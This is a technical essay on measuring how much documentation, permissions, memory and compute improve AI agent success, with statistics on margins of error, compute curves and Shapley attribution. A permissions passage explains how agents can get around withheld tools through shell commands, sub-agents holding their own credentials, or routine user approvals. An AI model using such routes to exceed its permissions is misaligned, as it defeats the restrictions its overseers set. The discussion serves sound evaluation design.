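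*AutoformBench* ran a better controlled test of access to the source textbook. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash attempted all 341 tasks with and without it, using the same workspace, settings, tools, budget, stopping rule and grader. Access to the textbook changed how individual proofs went, but neither model's success rate differed significantly between the conditions, and the number of turns and the cost were similar. Each task already supplied a formal statement and its surrounding context, which seem to have been enough without the textbook.

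Deleting files also doesn't remove what the model learned in training. A model that has read a popular library's documentation thousands of times may hardly need the manual. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) looked for a similar overlap between what agents can do with and without tools, using DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that work with images as well as text. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved in at least one setting without them. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. One comparison model, trained on data from the same pool but without any tool calls, matched or beat the tool-using agents on several benchmarks, including some on chart reading and mathematics.

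Those percentages probably overstate the overlap, because a problem counts as solvable without tools if any of the tool-free settings solved it. An agent that solves a problem half the time in each of two settings will solve it in at least one three quarters of the time. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* presents the analysis as attribution, not as an estimate of what the tools caused.

If a model already knows a library's manual, a low uplift from providing it is accurate for that model and library, but the result doesn't carry over to a library released after the model was trained. To measure how much documentation helps an agent that lacks the knowledge, experimenters can use material the model cannot have seen, such as a private code library or a set of invented facts.

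### Permissions: harder or impossible

An agent lacks a permission only if it has no way of performing the action. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can bring about, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. By this definition, removing a file-editing tool does not withhold write access from an agent that can still run shell commands. Sub-agents, which are helpers that the main agent starts, can also provide a way around a restriction because they may have their own credentials, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes. *AutoformBench* blocked such workarounds in its tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by disabling the agent's shell, web access and sub-agents.

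An agent might also ask for the withheld permission. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. If users approve requests this often, the withhold condition would measure little more than the delay caused by asking.

The software that carries out the agent's commands should enforce restrictions, because telling the agent not to use a tool is not enough. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, assume that this software will refuse to run any tool missing from the current list, even if the agent calls it by name. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need, using a benchmark called ToolPrivBench.

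A permission that one task requires may be irrelevant to another. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, an assistant works on the code-hosting site GitHub. One common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, for every repository the user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools, but fixing a failing build requires write access.

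Write access has an uplift of zero on the summary task. On the build repair task, an agent without write access always fails, so the uplift equals the success rate with it. An agent that repairs 62% of builds gets an uplift of 62 points, and a better agent would get more from the same permission. Because the repair obviously required writing, this number mostly reflects how good the agent is at the rest of the job. Before running anything, experimenters should mark the tasks that are impossible without the permission and report them separately from the tasks where it is only a convenience.

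*SimuVerity* (2026) measured the effect of a restriction that made tasks much harder but not impossible. Its agents build engineering models in Simulink, a program for simulating physical systems. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, attempted ten tasks from ten fields of engineering, three times each. In the restricted condition, it could build, inspect and compile a model but could not run a simulation. Its average score fell from 78.46 to 7.88, and it scored lower on every task. All 30 runs with simulation produced a model that ran and met the basic engineering requirements. Without simulation, 16 runs delivered a model, 10 of those models ran, and 4 met the requirements.

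This is a large uplift, but the experimenters chose tasks on which the agent did well with all its tools. This excludes tasks it fails with or without simulation, where the uplift would be close to zero. Choosing tasks by their high scores can also favour lucky runs, which inflates the difference if the same runs serve as the grant condition. The 71-point fall shows how much this agent relies on simulation for tasks it can do, and the fall would probably be smaller on a representative set of tasks.

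Another condition removed the whole specialized toolset, including simulation, and left the agent to work in batch mode. The score was 18.23, so removing more tools hurt performance less. With ten tasks, this could be noise, but it would also be expected if the agent could still run simulations from a script.

Iyer and Babu suggest two measures for checking whether a restriction caused a failure. Gold-tool exposure is the share of steps at which the agent can see the tool it needs next. The over-block rate is the share of tasks requiring authorization that fail because a tool the agent legitimately needed never appeared. Their method hides risky tools, such as one for sending email, until the task calls for them and a trusted source has confirmed the authorization. On a controlled benchmark, agents under this restriction still completed the tasks that required authorization, so even a permission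 that a task requires can be withheld for most of the episode without causing the task to fail.

### Memory: one kind against another, or against none

To withhold memory, experimenters start every session with an empty memory store. They also reset the files and websites, because an agent that left a to-do list in its project folder could read it in the next session. To grant memory, they first have the agent fill the store by working through practice tasks. They then freeze the store for the test, because otherwise each episode would depend on earlier ones and the order of the tasks would affect the result.

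*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, on 701 tasks that span several sessions, in shopping, travel planning, web search, mathematics and physics. With its full history in the prompt, the model completed 16% of tasks, averaged over the five domains. It completed 12% to 15% with four memory agents, which store information from earlier sessions and retrieve it later, and 17% to 23% with four systems that retrieve relevant passages from stored text. Du reports that replacing an active memory agent with a long-context baseline on this benchmark cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%, but the original results show no such fall.

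The long-context baseline sometimes did much better than the memory agents. On the travel tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.89 out of 1 for partial success when it had its full history, but only 0.15 and 0.12 with two of the memory agents. Stored information helps little if the agent does not retrieve it when needed. In one shopping episode, the retrieval system returned the compatibility rules but not the record of which soundbar the agent had bought, and the agent chose a television mount that broke the rules.

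He and colleagues found that external memory helped with web search, where the history of a single subtask can exceed 120,000 tokens. Memory agents raised the success rate there from 6% to between 10% and 24%. They also report gains in mathematics and physics, but in those domains the memory agents scored lower on average than GPT-5.1-mini with the full history. Only the passage-retrieval systems matched or beat it on average.

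None of these comparisons includes a withhold condition, because an agent with its full history in the prompt has a complete memory. They show which form of memory works best, but not how much having a memory helps. Du's survey blurs a similar distinction when it reports a 15.3-fold difference in speed for Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. One passage gives this as the effect of removing Voyager's library of skills, while a table gives it as Voyager's lead over earlier agents, which differed from Voyager in other ways too. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), a matched study of memory systems, avoids this problem by excluding from its baselines scores that others obtained with a different model and protocol.

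Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared agents with and without memory. They tested three models in simulations of household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). The agents practiced for ten rounds, storing a record of each attempt, and then tried new tasks while the stored records stayed fixed. The table shows the percentage of new tasks each model solved without memory and with these records, averaged over three repetitions.

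| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.3 → 41.6 | 33.3 → 45.3 | 9.4 → 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4 → 84.4 | 36.0 → 50.7 | 27.2 → 43.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 72.7 → 96.0 | 43.3 → 48.0 | 44.2 → 51.7 |

Records of past attempts helped in all nine cases, by 4.7 to 23.3 points, with a mean of 12.9. This is the best evidence here that a resource helps across several kinds of task. But the records came from practice on the same benchmark, so the results don't show whether records of shopping tasks would help with chores. The gains also include any effect of the longer prompt.

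Adding more memory can cancel the benefit of having any. When the agents stored conclusions, such as rules and summaries, as well as records, their average success over the nine cases was 49.3%, compared with 53.5% with records alone. A mistaken rule can shape later attempts, and the agent may then draw the same rule from its records of those attempts. In a further test, Llama-4-Scout solved 54.7% of the household tasks when it discarded such guidance after each task, but only 26.7% when it kept the guidance for later tasks, slightly less than with no memory at all.

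In both benchmarks, memory carries over from earlier tasks or sessions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, studied memory within a single long task. They left the agent unchanged and added a second model, which kept notes on the agent's progress and occasionally reminded the agent of things such as a forgotten requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service.

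The model keeping the notes was Claude Opus 4.6, which is stronger than Sonnet 4.5, so part of the gain may have come from its judgement rather than the notes. When Opus 4.6 also did the tasks, it gained only 2.4 and 2.5 points. That result fits this explanation, but also the simpler one that a stronger agent forgets less. Wu and colleagues ran a near-placebo in which the second model only gave advice, and found that reminders based on notes worked better.

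### How many runs an estimate needs

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. A pass-or-fail reward with success probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half. With 100 tasks and five runs per task, each condition averages 500 episodes, so the variance of its mean is 0.25/500. Uplift is the difference between two such means, and their variances add:

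standard error = √(2 × 0.25/500) ≈ 0.032

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about ±6 points. A resource with no effect could easily appear to add or subtract 5 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to ±3 points takes 22 runs per condition on every task, or 4,400 episodes instead of 1,000.

These figures are for the worst case, in which the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task. The margin is smaller if the 50% success rate comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the agent passes half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, five runs per condition give a margin of ±3.7 points.

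A result of "no significant difference" has to be read with its margin of error in mind. With one run per task and success near 50%, even 341 tasks (the size of *AutoformBench*) leave a margin of about ±7.5 points. A comparison of that size could rule out a large uplift but might well miss one of 4 points.

Breadth is especially sensitive to this noise. With five runs per condition, a resource with no effect would appear to raise the success rate by at least 20 percentage points on about 38% of tasks whose true success rate is 50%. Running the withhold condition twice and treating one batch as the grant condition can show how much of the measured breadth is due to chance.

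The margin of ±6 points applies only to the 100 tasks in the suite. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would have somewhat different uplifts, so generalizing to new tasks adds error. If the true uplift has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the added standard error is 20/√100, or 2 points, however many times the agent repeats each task. Combined with the run-to-run error, this widens the margin from ±6.2 to ±7.3 points. Using 22 runs per condition on each task narrows it only to ±4.9. Spreading the same 4,400 episodes over 440 tasks, with five runs per condition, would narrow it to ±3.5, so it is better to use extra episodes on new tasks than on more runs of the same tasks.

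Experimenters can calculate the standard error of the average difference by dividing the standard deviation of the per-task differences by the square root of the number of tasks. This accounts for both run-to-run noise and the choice of tasks, as long as the tasks are independent. Ten tasks from one code repository probably aren't, because documentation that helps with one is likely to help with the others. Repeating an experiment on the same tasks, as Wang and colleagues did three times, helps estimate run-to-run noise but not how results would differ on other tasks.

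### Floors and ceilings

Success rates can't show uplift on a task that the agent fails both with and without the resource. On the travel tasks in MemoryArena, the success rate rounded to zero for every kind of memory, so it couldn't show which kinds were useful. Each plan has 30 slots to fill, many with constraints that depend on other travellers' plans, and one mistake is enough to fail.

Partial credit can show differences that success rates miss. When He and colleagues measured the share of constraints each plan satisfied, GPT-5.1-mini scored 0.52 with its full history and between 0 and 0.35 with the memory agents. But partial credit does not always help. *Harness the Memory* (2026) used the same travel tasks with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and every kind of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0% even with credit for partly satisfied constraints.

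An agent can score very low for reasons unrelated to the resource. He et al. gave an agent the correct results of earlier subtasks, along with short descriptions of how to proceed. Its success rate rose by 16 points in mathematics, but by only 5 in travel planning and web search and 1.6 in shopping. Even agents with their full history in the prompt often could not work out what followed from it. They satisfied 48% of the travel constraints that depended on the shortest chains of earlier decisions, but only 15% of those that depended on the longest.

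High baseline scores hide uplift in the same way. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B-it solved 72.7% of the household tasks without any memory, so memory could add at most 27.3 points. Storing records, conclusions or both raised its score to between 92.7% and 96.0%, which leaves little room to tell the three kinds of store apart. Llama-4-Scout was far from the maximum score on the same tasks, and its results with the three kinds of store ranged more widely, from 33.3% to 42.7%.

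Dropping tasks that are too hard or too easy is reasonable when comparing two memory designs, provided that separate pilot runs determine which tasks to drop. It is wrong when estimating how a resource affects training, because the resource's zero effect on those tasks is real for the agent at that stage, even if an effect appears at a later checkpoint.

It therefore helps to report how much of the suite's weight lies at the floor or the ceiling, alongside the breadth. Suppose a resource has a breadth of 30%. If the agent fails all the remaining tasks both with and without the resource, the breadth could rise a good deal as the agent improves. If the agent passes about half of its attempts at those tasks in both conditions, the resource could have raised the pass rate but didn't.

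## Measuring compute as a curve

An agent can do some tasks without a manual or write access, but none without compute, so the uplift from having any compute at all equals the agent's success rate, as with a permission that the task requires. It is more useful to compare two nonzero budgets, though the result depends on which two. Suppose an agent passes 20% of tasks with 100,000 tokens, 50% with 1 million and 52% with 10 million. The first tenfold increase has an uplift of 30 points and the second has an uplift of 2. Depending on which pair they tested, an experimenter could conclude that extra compute helps a lot or hardly at all. A curve of mean reward against budget shows the uplift between any two budgets.

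### Building the curve

The direct method is to run every task at several budgets and stop each run when its budget runs out. The budgets should grow by a roughly constant factor, for example 100,000, 300,000, 1 million and 3 million tokens, because another 100,000 tokens may matter a lot to an agent that has 100,000 but very little to one that has 10 million. For the same reason, these curves usually have a logarithmic budget axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width.

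A cheaper method is to do one set of long runs and read the smaller budgets off them. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For each run *i*, they recorded the best score *s*ᵢ that any of its submissions earned and the number of tokens *κ*ᵢ the run had used when it first earned that score. The run's score at budget *t* is then:

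*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all runs. For example, one of four runs might first succeed at 50,000 tokens, another at 400,000, a third at 3 million, and the fourth never. The curve would then be 25% at a budget of 100,000 tokens, 50% at 1 million and 75% at 10 million.

This method also measures gains more precisely. When the curve comes from a single set of 500 pass-or-fail runs, the gain between two budgets is the share of runs that first succeed between them. If ten runs do, the gain is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points if the runs are independent. With two separate sets of 500 runs, the standard error could be as high as 3.2 points.

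However, a curve that tracks the best submission so far can never fall, so it can't show when extra compute hurts performance. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or last submission of runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most of their benchmarks. The drop was largest in medicine, where models reached a correct answer and then changed it. Someone estimating the value of compute in training should score whichever answer the training process rewards.

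### The AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used five benchmarks: TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and the hard subset of HealthBench (medical conversations, which a model grades against criteria written by doctors). The agents could run commands and Python code on the first three, but had no tools on the last two.

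The budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, counting both the text a model read and the text it wrote. Such large budgets were usable because a summary replaced the earlier parts of the running text whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and because the agent could submit up to 999 answers. The run ended, however, if another model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

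Each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times with "oracle" feedback, for almost 24,000 runs in total. Without feedback, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. With oracle feedback, it learned whether its answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

They then compared each model's score at the budget typical of published evaluations with its score at the expanded budget. Published limits for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are in hours or turns, so McFadyen and colleagues converted them into the number of tokens their own agents had used by that point, and measured the gain from the top of the resulting range. The table shows the mean gain across the six models, pooling both feedback conditions, with its spread (apparently the standard deviation across models). The last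 two columns are calculated from these figures and do not appear in the study.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Budget in tokens | Mean gain in points | Tenfold increases | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3M → 10M | +1.26 ± 0.99 | 0.14 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16M → 30M | +0.27 ± 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M → 10M | +11.67 ± 10.99 | 1.00 | 11.7 |
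| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64K → 5M | +11.87 ± 10.40 | 1.89 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16K → 10M | +0.32 ± 0.42 | 2.80 | 0.1 |

### Comparing equal doses

The mean gains look like a ranking of how much compute helps with each kind of work, but the agents did not get equal doses of it. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold, while the budget for TerminalBench grew by little more than a third. One way to put the doses on a common scale is to count tenfold increases:

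tenfold increases = log₁₀(expanded budget ÷ typical budget)

For Humanity's Last Exam, log₁₀(5,000,000 ÷ 64,000) is about 1.89, and dividing the gain of 11.87 points by 1.89 gives 6.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. For TerminalBench, the same calculation converts a gain of 1.26 points to 9.2 points per tenfold increase.

This adjustment changes the order. By raw gain, Humanity's Last Exam comes first and TerminalBench a distant third. Per tenfold increase, FrontierMath comes first, TerminalBench second and Humanity's Last Exam third, and SWE-Bench Pro moves above HealthBench at the bottom. The order is the same in each feedback condition separately. The adjustment also reconciles two of the study's claims about TerminalBench, that it has little headroom beyond typical budgets and that it is one of the clearest cases where 10 million tokens were not enough. Both can be true if the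 curve was still rising at a good rate and the experiment covered only a short stretch of it.

Breadth, the share of tasks that gain more than 5 points, also changes, from 40% by raw gain to 60% by gain per tenfold increase in compute. These figures count each benchmark as one task with equal weight, but a real training mixture would weight them differently.

These adjusted figures are rough. Dividing by the number of tenfold increases treats the curve as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but real curves bend. The TerminalBench figure is the least reliable because its gain was measured over only about a seventh of a tenfold increase, and scaling it up to a full one multiplies the error too. Its spread becomes about ±7 points, compared with ±5.5 for Humanity's Last Exam, so the order of those two could easily be wrong. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks. HealthBench awards partial credit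 on its own scale, so a point there isn't equivalent to a percentage point of tasks solved.

The starting budgets are also uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues describe the typical limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench as output tokens in one place and total tokens in another. If the gains start from 64,000 and 16,000 output tokens, the starting budgets in total tokens were higher, so the doses were smaller and the gains per tenfold increase were larger.

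A more basic problem is that agents often leave their budget unused. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the agent kept repeating its answer, before it ran out of tokens. The budget grew 625-fold, but the compute agents used grew by far less. The rule that stopped repetitive runs may have contributed to this low uptake. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of runs without feedback (34.5%) used up the budget. Reporting the average number of tokens used at each budget, alongside the reward, would show whether a curve is flat because extra compute didn't help or because agents didn't use it.

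### The slope at the cap

The end of a curve shows whether a still larger budget would probably help. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope there from the last doubling of the budget. If *y*(*t*) is the height of the curve at budget *t*, then:

slope at the cap = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] ÷ log₁₀(2)

A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, since log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.301. If a model solves 60.0% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 60.6% within 10 million, the slope is 0.6 ÷ 0.301, or about 2 percentage points per tenfold increase. A curve counted as having levelled off if this slope was below 1 point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

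By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens but had levelled off on HealthBench within the typical budget of 16,000. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed data from earlier security tests, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens for 71 short hacking challenges and up to 100 million for a simulated attack on a company network. All ten models tested on the short challenges were still improving at the cap, as were three of the five tested on the network attack.

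The two models that levelled off on the network attack probably did so for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack's 32 steps. A slope near zero can reflect a floor or a ceiling, so a report needs to give the curve's height alongside its slope.

With few runs, the 1-point threshold is also very sensitive to chance. Each FrontierMath curve covers one model in one feedback condition and is based on 60 runs. If just one of those runs first succeeds in the second half of the budget, the curve rises by 1.7 points and the slope is 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs per curve, two late successes are enough to cross the threshold. This may be why the SWE-Bench Pro results followed no clear pattern. Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it.

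### The same budget, spent differently

Every curve depends on how the token budget is used. The runs described so far put the whole budget into one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues also calculated success rates for ten shorter attempts sharing the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, where a score above the median counted as a success. The gain was only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, where agents need many steps to make progress. On FrontierMath, ten attempts did better than one only once the total budget reached about 9 million tokens.

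So HealthBench scores barely rise with longer attempts but seem to rise strongly with more attempts. Part of this gain is probably an artefact of grading errors. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from about 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues point out that its scores were too high about as often as too low, and argue that the errors cancel out. They would cancel in an average, but a rule that accepts any one of ten attempts favours those that the grader scored too high. The rule also assumes that someone can tell which of the ten attempts to keep.

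Feedback also makes a large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, the expanded budget raised scores by 15.5 points when agents learned whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points when they did not. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on 15 hard programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4. Gains levelled off as the budget grew, both for longer reasoning and for making several attempts and keeping the best. The latter reached 86.7%, even though the real tests were used to choose the best attempt. Agents that ran the tests and revised their code in response climbed towards 100%. That gap is two tasks, and the tests that guided the revisions also determined the score, so its size may not carry over to other work.

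Test results are information, so if agents receive them, the curve measures the combined effect of compute and information. To isolate compute, experimenters should fix the feedback, the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them, and vary only the compute budget. For the conjecture about training, the fixed settings should match the ones used in training.

### Runs that stop at a real limit

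An agent's performance on a small budget can be estimated from the early part of a long run if the agent would have started the same way with the small budget. This should be true when the agent doesn't know its budget, because the cap then has no effect until it ends the run.

An agent that knows its budget may behave differently from the first step. With 150,000 tokens, it might read only part of the project, submit a rough answer early, or abandon a hard approach sooner. Suppose an agent with 5 million tokens spends the first million exploring and submits a correct answer at 1.2 million. The curve shows no reward for that run at 1 million. If the agent would have explored less and solved the task when told it had only 1 million tokens, the curve understates reward at that budget and overstates the uplift from a larger one. The error can also go the other way, if an agent that knows its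 budget rushes and fails a task it would have solved within that budget at its usual pace. McFadyen and colleagues do not say whether their models knew their budgets.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, combined both methods in tests by government AI institutes from several countries. Two open models, E and F, attempted 40 difficult hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from InterCode, with ten runs per task. Some runs had a limit of 2.5 million tokens and others 5 million. The testers used the completed runs to estimate success at limits from 10,000 tokens upwards, and plotted the actual 2.5-million and 5-million results on the same chart. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Because the actual limits were on the flat part of the curve, the comparison can't show whether the estimates hold at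 low limits, where the curve is steep and an agent would have most reason to save tokens.

The exercise showed that running out of tokens is poor evidence that an agent needed more. Model E hit its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, yet doubling the limit barely changed its success rate. In 28.9% of its runs, it made the same tool call with identical arguments at least three times in a row. Model F usually stopped long before the limit and reached it in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts.

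A practical compromise is to read the full curve off long runs, then check it with separate runs limited to two or three smaller budgets, telling the agent its budget if it would know it in training or use. If every run uses its whole budget, adding one run at each of 100,000, 300,000 and 1 million tokens for every 3-million-token run increases total token use by less than half. The percentage increase is larger if many of the long runs finish early.

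### Different models, different curves

In the AI Security Institute's data, newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Once models began to succeed, newer models' scores tended to rise more steeply with budget on the hacking challenges, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but release date had little or no relation to steepness on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. In *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026), newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to control simulated robots. More interaction or more reasoning also raised their success, until it levelled off at a point that varied between models.

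Two models can respond very differently to added compute, even on identical tasks. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their low, medium and high reasoning settings on 161 office-style tasks, such as scheduling and coordinating several online services. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed in all three runs and the average number of tokens it wrote per run.

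| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.4: passed all three | GPT-5.4: tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro: passed all three | Gemini 3.1 Pro: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 2,381 | 32.3% | 1,659 |
| Medium | 61.5% | 3,631 | 34.2% | 2,014 |
| High | 60.2% | 5,518 | 55.9% | 4,342 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points from the low setting to the high one, while GPT-5.4's scores stayed within 3.7 points across low, medium and high. Differences in token growth don't explain this, since the number of tokens rose by similar factors from low to high, 2.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. Uneven steps between settings may explain part of Gemini's sudden jump from medium to high, because it wrote only about a fifth more tokens on medium than on low. The settings also aren't comparable across models, since GPT-5.4 wrote more tokens on low than Gemini 3.1 Pro did on medium.

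With 161 tasks, the margin of error on a difference between two settings is at most about ±11 points, so the changes for GPT-5.4 could be noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 23.6 points is too large to be noise, but it may overstate the change in mean reward because a task counted only if the model passed it three times in a row. If all the tasks were equally hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its chance of passing a single run would have risen from 69% to 82%, a gain of about 14 points. That gain would still be large, and GPT-5.4 gained little or nothing on the same tasks from a similar increase in compute, so one model's curve can't be used in place of another's.

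## Measuring several resources together

The tests described so far grant or withhold one resource at a time, and their results depend on the agent's other resources. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a retrieval tool that helps only when a summarizer shortens its output. Removing the retrieval tool from an agent that has both shows what the tool adds when the summarizer is present, but not what it would add without one.

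### Complements and substitutes

Two resources are complements if each helps an agent more when it also has the other, and substitutes if each helps less. Suppose some tasks use data from a private server, which the agent can reach only with both network access and a credential, such as a password. Other tasks use an unfamiliar library, whose commands the agent can look up in a manual or through web search. The table shows invented success rates for both cases.

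| The agent has | Network access and credential | Manual and web search |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Either one alone | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An experimenter who adds one resource at a time to a bare agent finds an uplift of 0 for network access and for the credential, and 0.4 for the manual and for web search. An experimenter who removes one resource at a time from a fully equipped agent finds the reverse. Each test makes one pair look useless. The removal test also counts the same gain twice, because it assigns 0.4 each to network access and the credential, which together add only 0.4.

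The interaction between two resources measures how far they are from simply adding up:

interaction = (reward with both) − (reward with one) − (reward with the other) + (reward with neither)

This is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.4 for the complements and 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4 for the substitutes. It is zero if each resource adds the same amount whether or not the agent has the other.

*Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) reports a strong case of complements. Its agent tests mobile apps and has semantic, procedural and episodic memory, which usually mean memory for facts, for how to do things and for past events. The agent passed all 12 runs with all three kinds of memory, and 6 when the experimenters hid only its episodic memory. It passed none when they hid only its semantic memory or only its procedural memory, the same as when they hid all three. The losses from hiding each kind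 separately add up to 30 runs, more than the 12 the agent could lose. Those 12 runs repeated just four tasks, so they are weak evidence of how common such strong complements are.

The dependence can also be mostly one-way. The agent in *LabBook* (2026) spends 30 rounds looking for better solutions to optimization problems. On a geometry problem, it scored about 0.633 without any memory, and carrying notes from round to round did not improve this. Letting it look up its earlier experiments raised the score to 0.887 without notes, and adding notes then raised it to 0.945. A delivery-routing problem showed the same pattern.

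### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. If an agent receives resources one at a time, its success rate may change with each addition. A resource's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

Network access and the credential can be added in either order. In both orders, the first adds 0 and the second adds 0.4, so each has a Shapley value of (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2. With the manual and web search, the first adds 0.4 and the second adds 0, so each of these also has a Shapley value of 0.2.

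All four resources get the same value, although the resources in one pair help only when the agent has both, and in the other pair the second resource adds nothing once the agent has the first. Two unrelated resources that always added 0.2 each would also get that value. In both invented cases, granting a single resource changes the success rate by either 0.4 or zero, never by 0.2.

For *n* resources, let *v*(*S*) be the mean reward of an agent that has the set of resources *S*. The Shapley value of resource *i* is:

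*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of resources in *S*. The fraction is the share of all *n*! orders in which exactly the resources in *S* are added before *i*. With three resources, the uplift from adding *i* gets a weight of 1/3 when the agent has neither of the others, 1/3 when it has both, and 1/6 for each of the two cases where it has just one.

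Shapley values add up to the difference between having every resource and having none, so they don't count any gain twice. The Shapley value for a weighted suite is the weighted average of the values on its tasks. Breadth can't be calculated from that average, so one has to calculate the value on each task and then count how many exceed the threshold.

### Full factorial designs

A full factorial design runs the task suite with every combination of resources, so *k* resources require 2ᵏ conditions. With 100 tasks and five runs per task, five resources take 32 × 500 = 16,000 episodes and ten take 512,000. But every episode helps to estimate the average effect of every resource, because each resource is present in half of the combinations.

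*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools on 400 theorems. The agent, GPT-5.2, had to translate each theorem from English into Lean, but not prove it. The tools were compiler feedback on errors in the agent's code, search for looking up definitions, and a smaller model trained for this kind of translation, which could supply a draft. A translation succeeded if it compiled and a language model judged that it meant the same as the original. The agent succeeded on 19.75% of theorems with no tools and 60.5% with all three. The table shows each tool's uplift in percentage points. The Shapley values were calculated from the published success rates and do not appear in the study.

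| Tool | Added alone | Lost when removed from the full set | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback | +41.5 | +24.5 | +32.5 |
| Search | +13.25 | +1.75 | +7.0 |
| Draft translation | +4.75 | −1.5 | +1.2 |

Search and compiler feedback are substitutes here, since error messages reveal much of what the agent would otherwise look up. A removal test alone would have suggested that search hardly matters. Search also saved the agent effort, which the success rate doesn't measure. When the agent had feedback but no draft translations, adding search cut its compiler runs by about 30%. Draft translations helped the agent when it had no other resources and slightly hurt it when it had all the others, although the 1.5-point loss could easily be noise.

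The figures in the "added alone" column are probably somewhat too high. The agent without tools made a single attempt, while an agent with any tool worked in a loop of many steps, so the figures include any gain from the loop itself.

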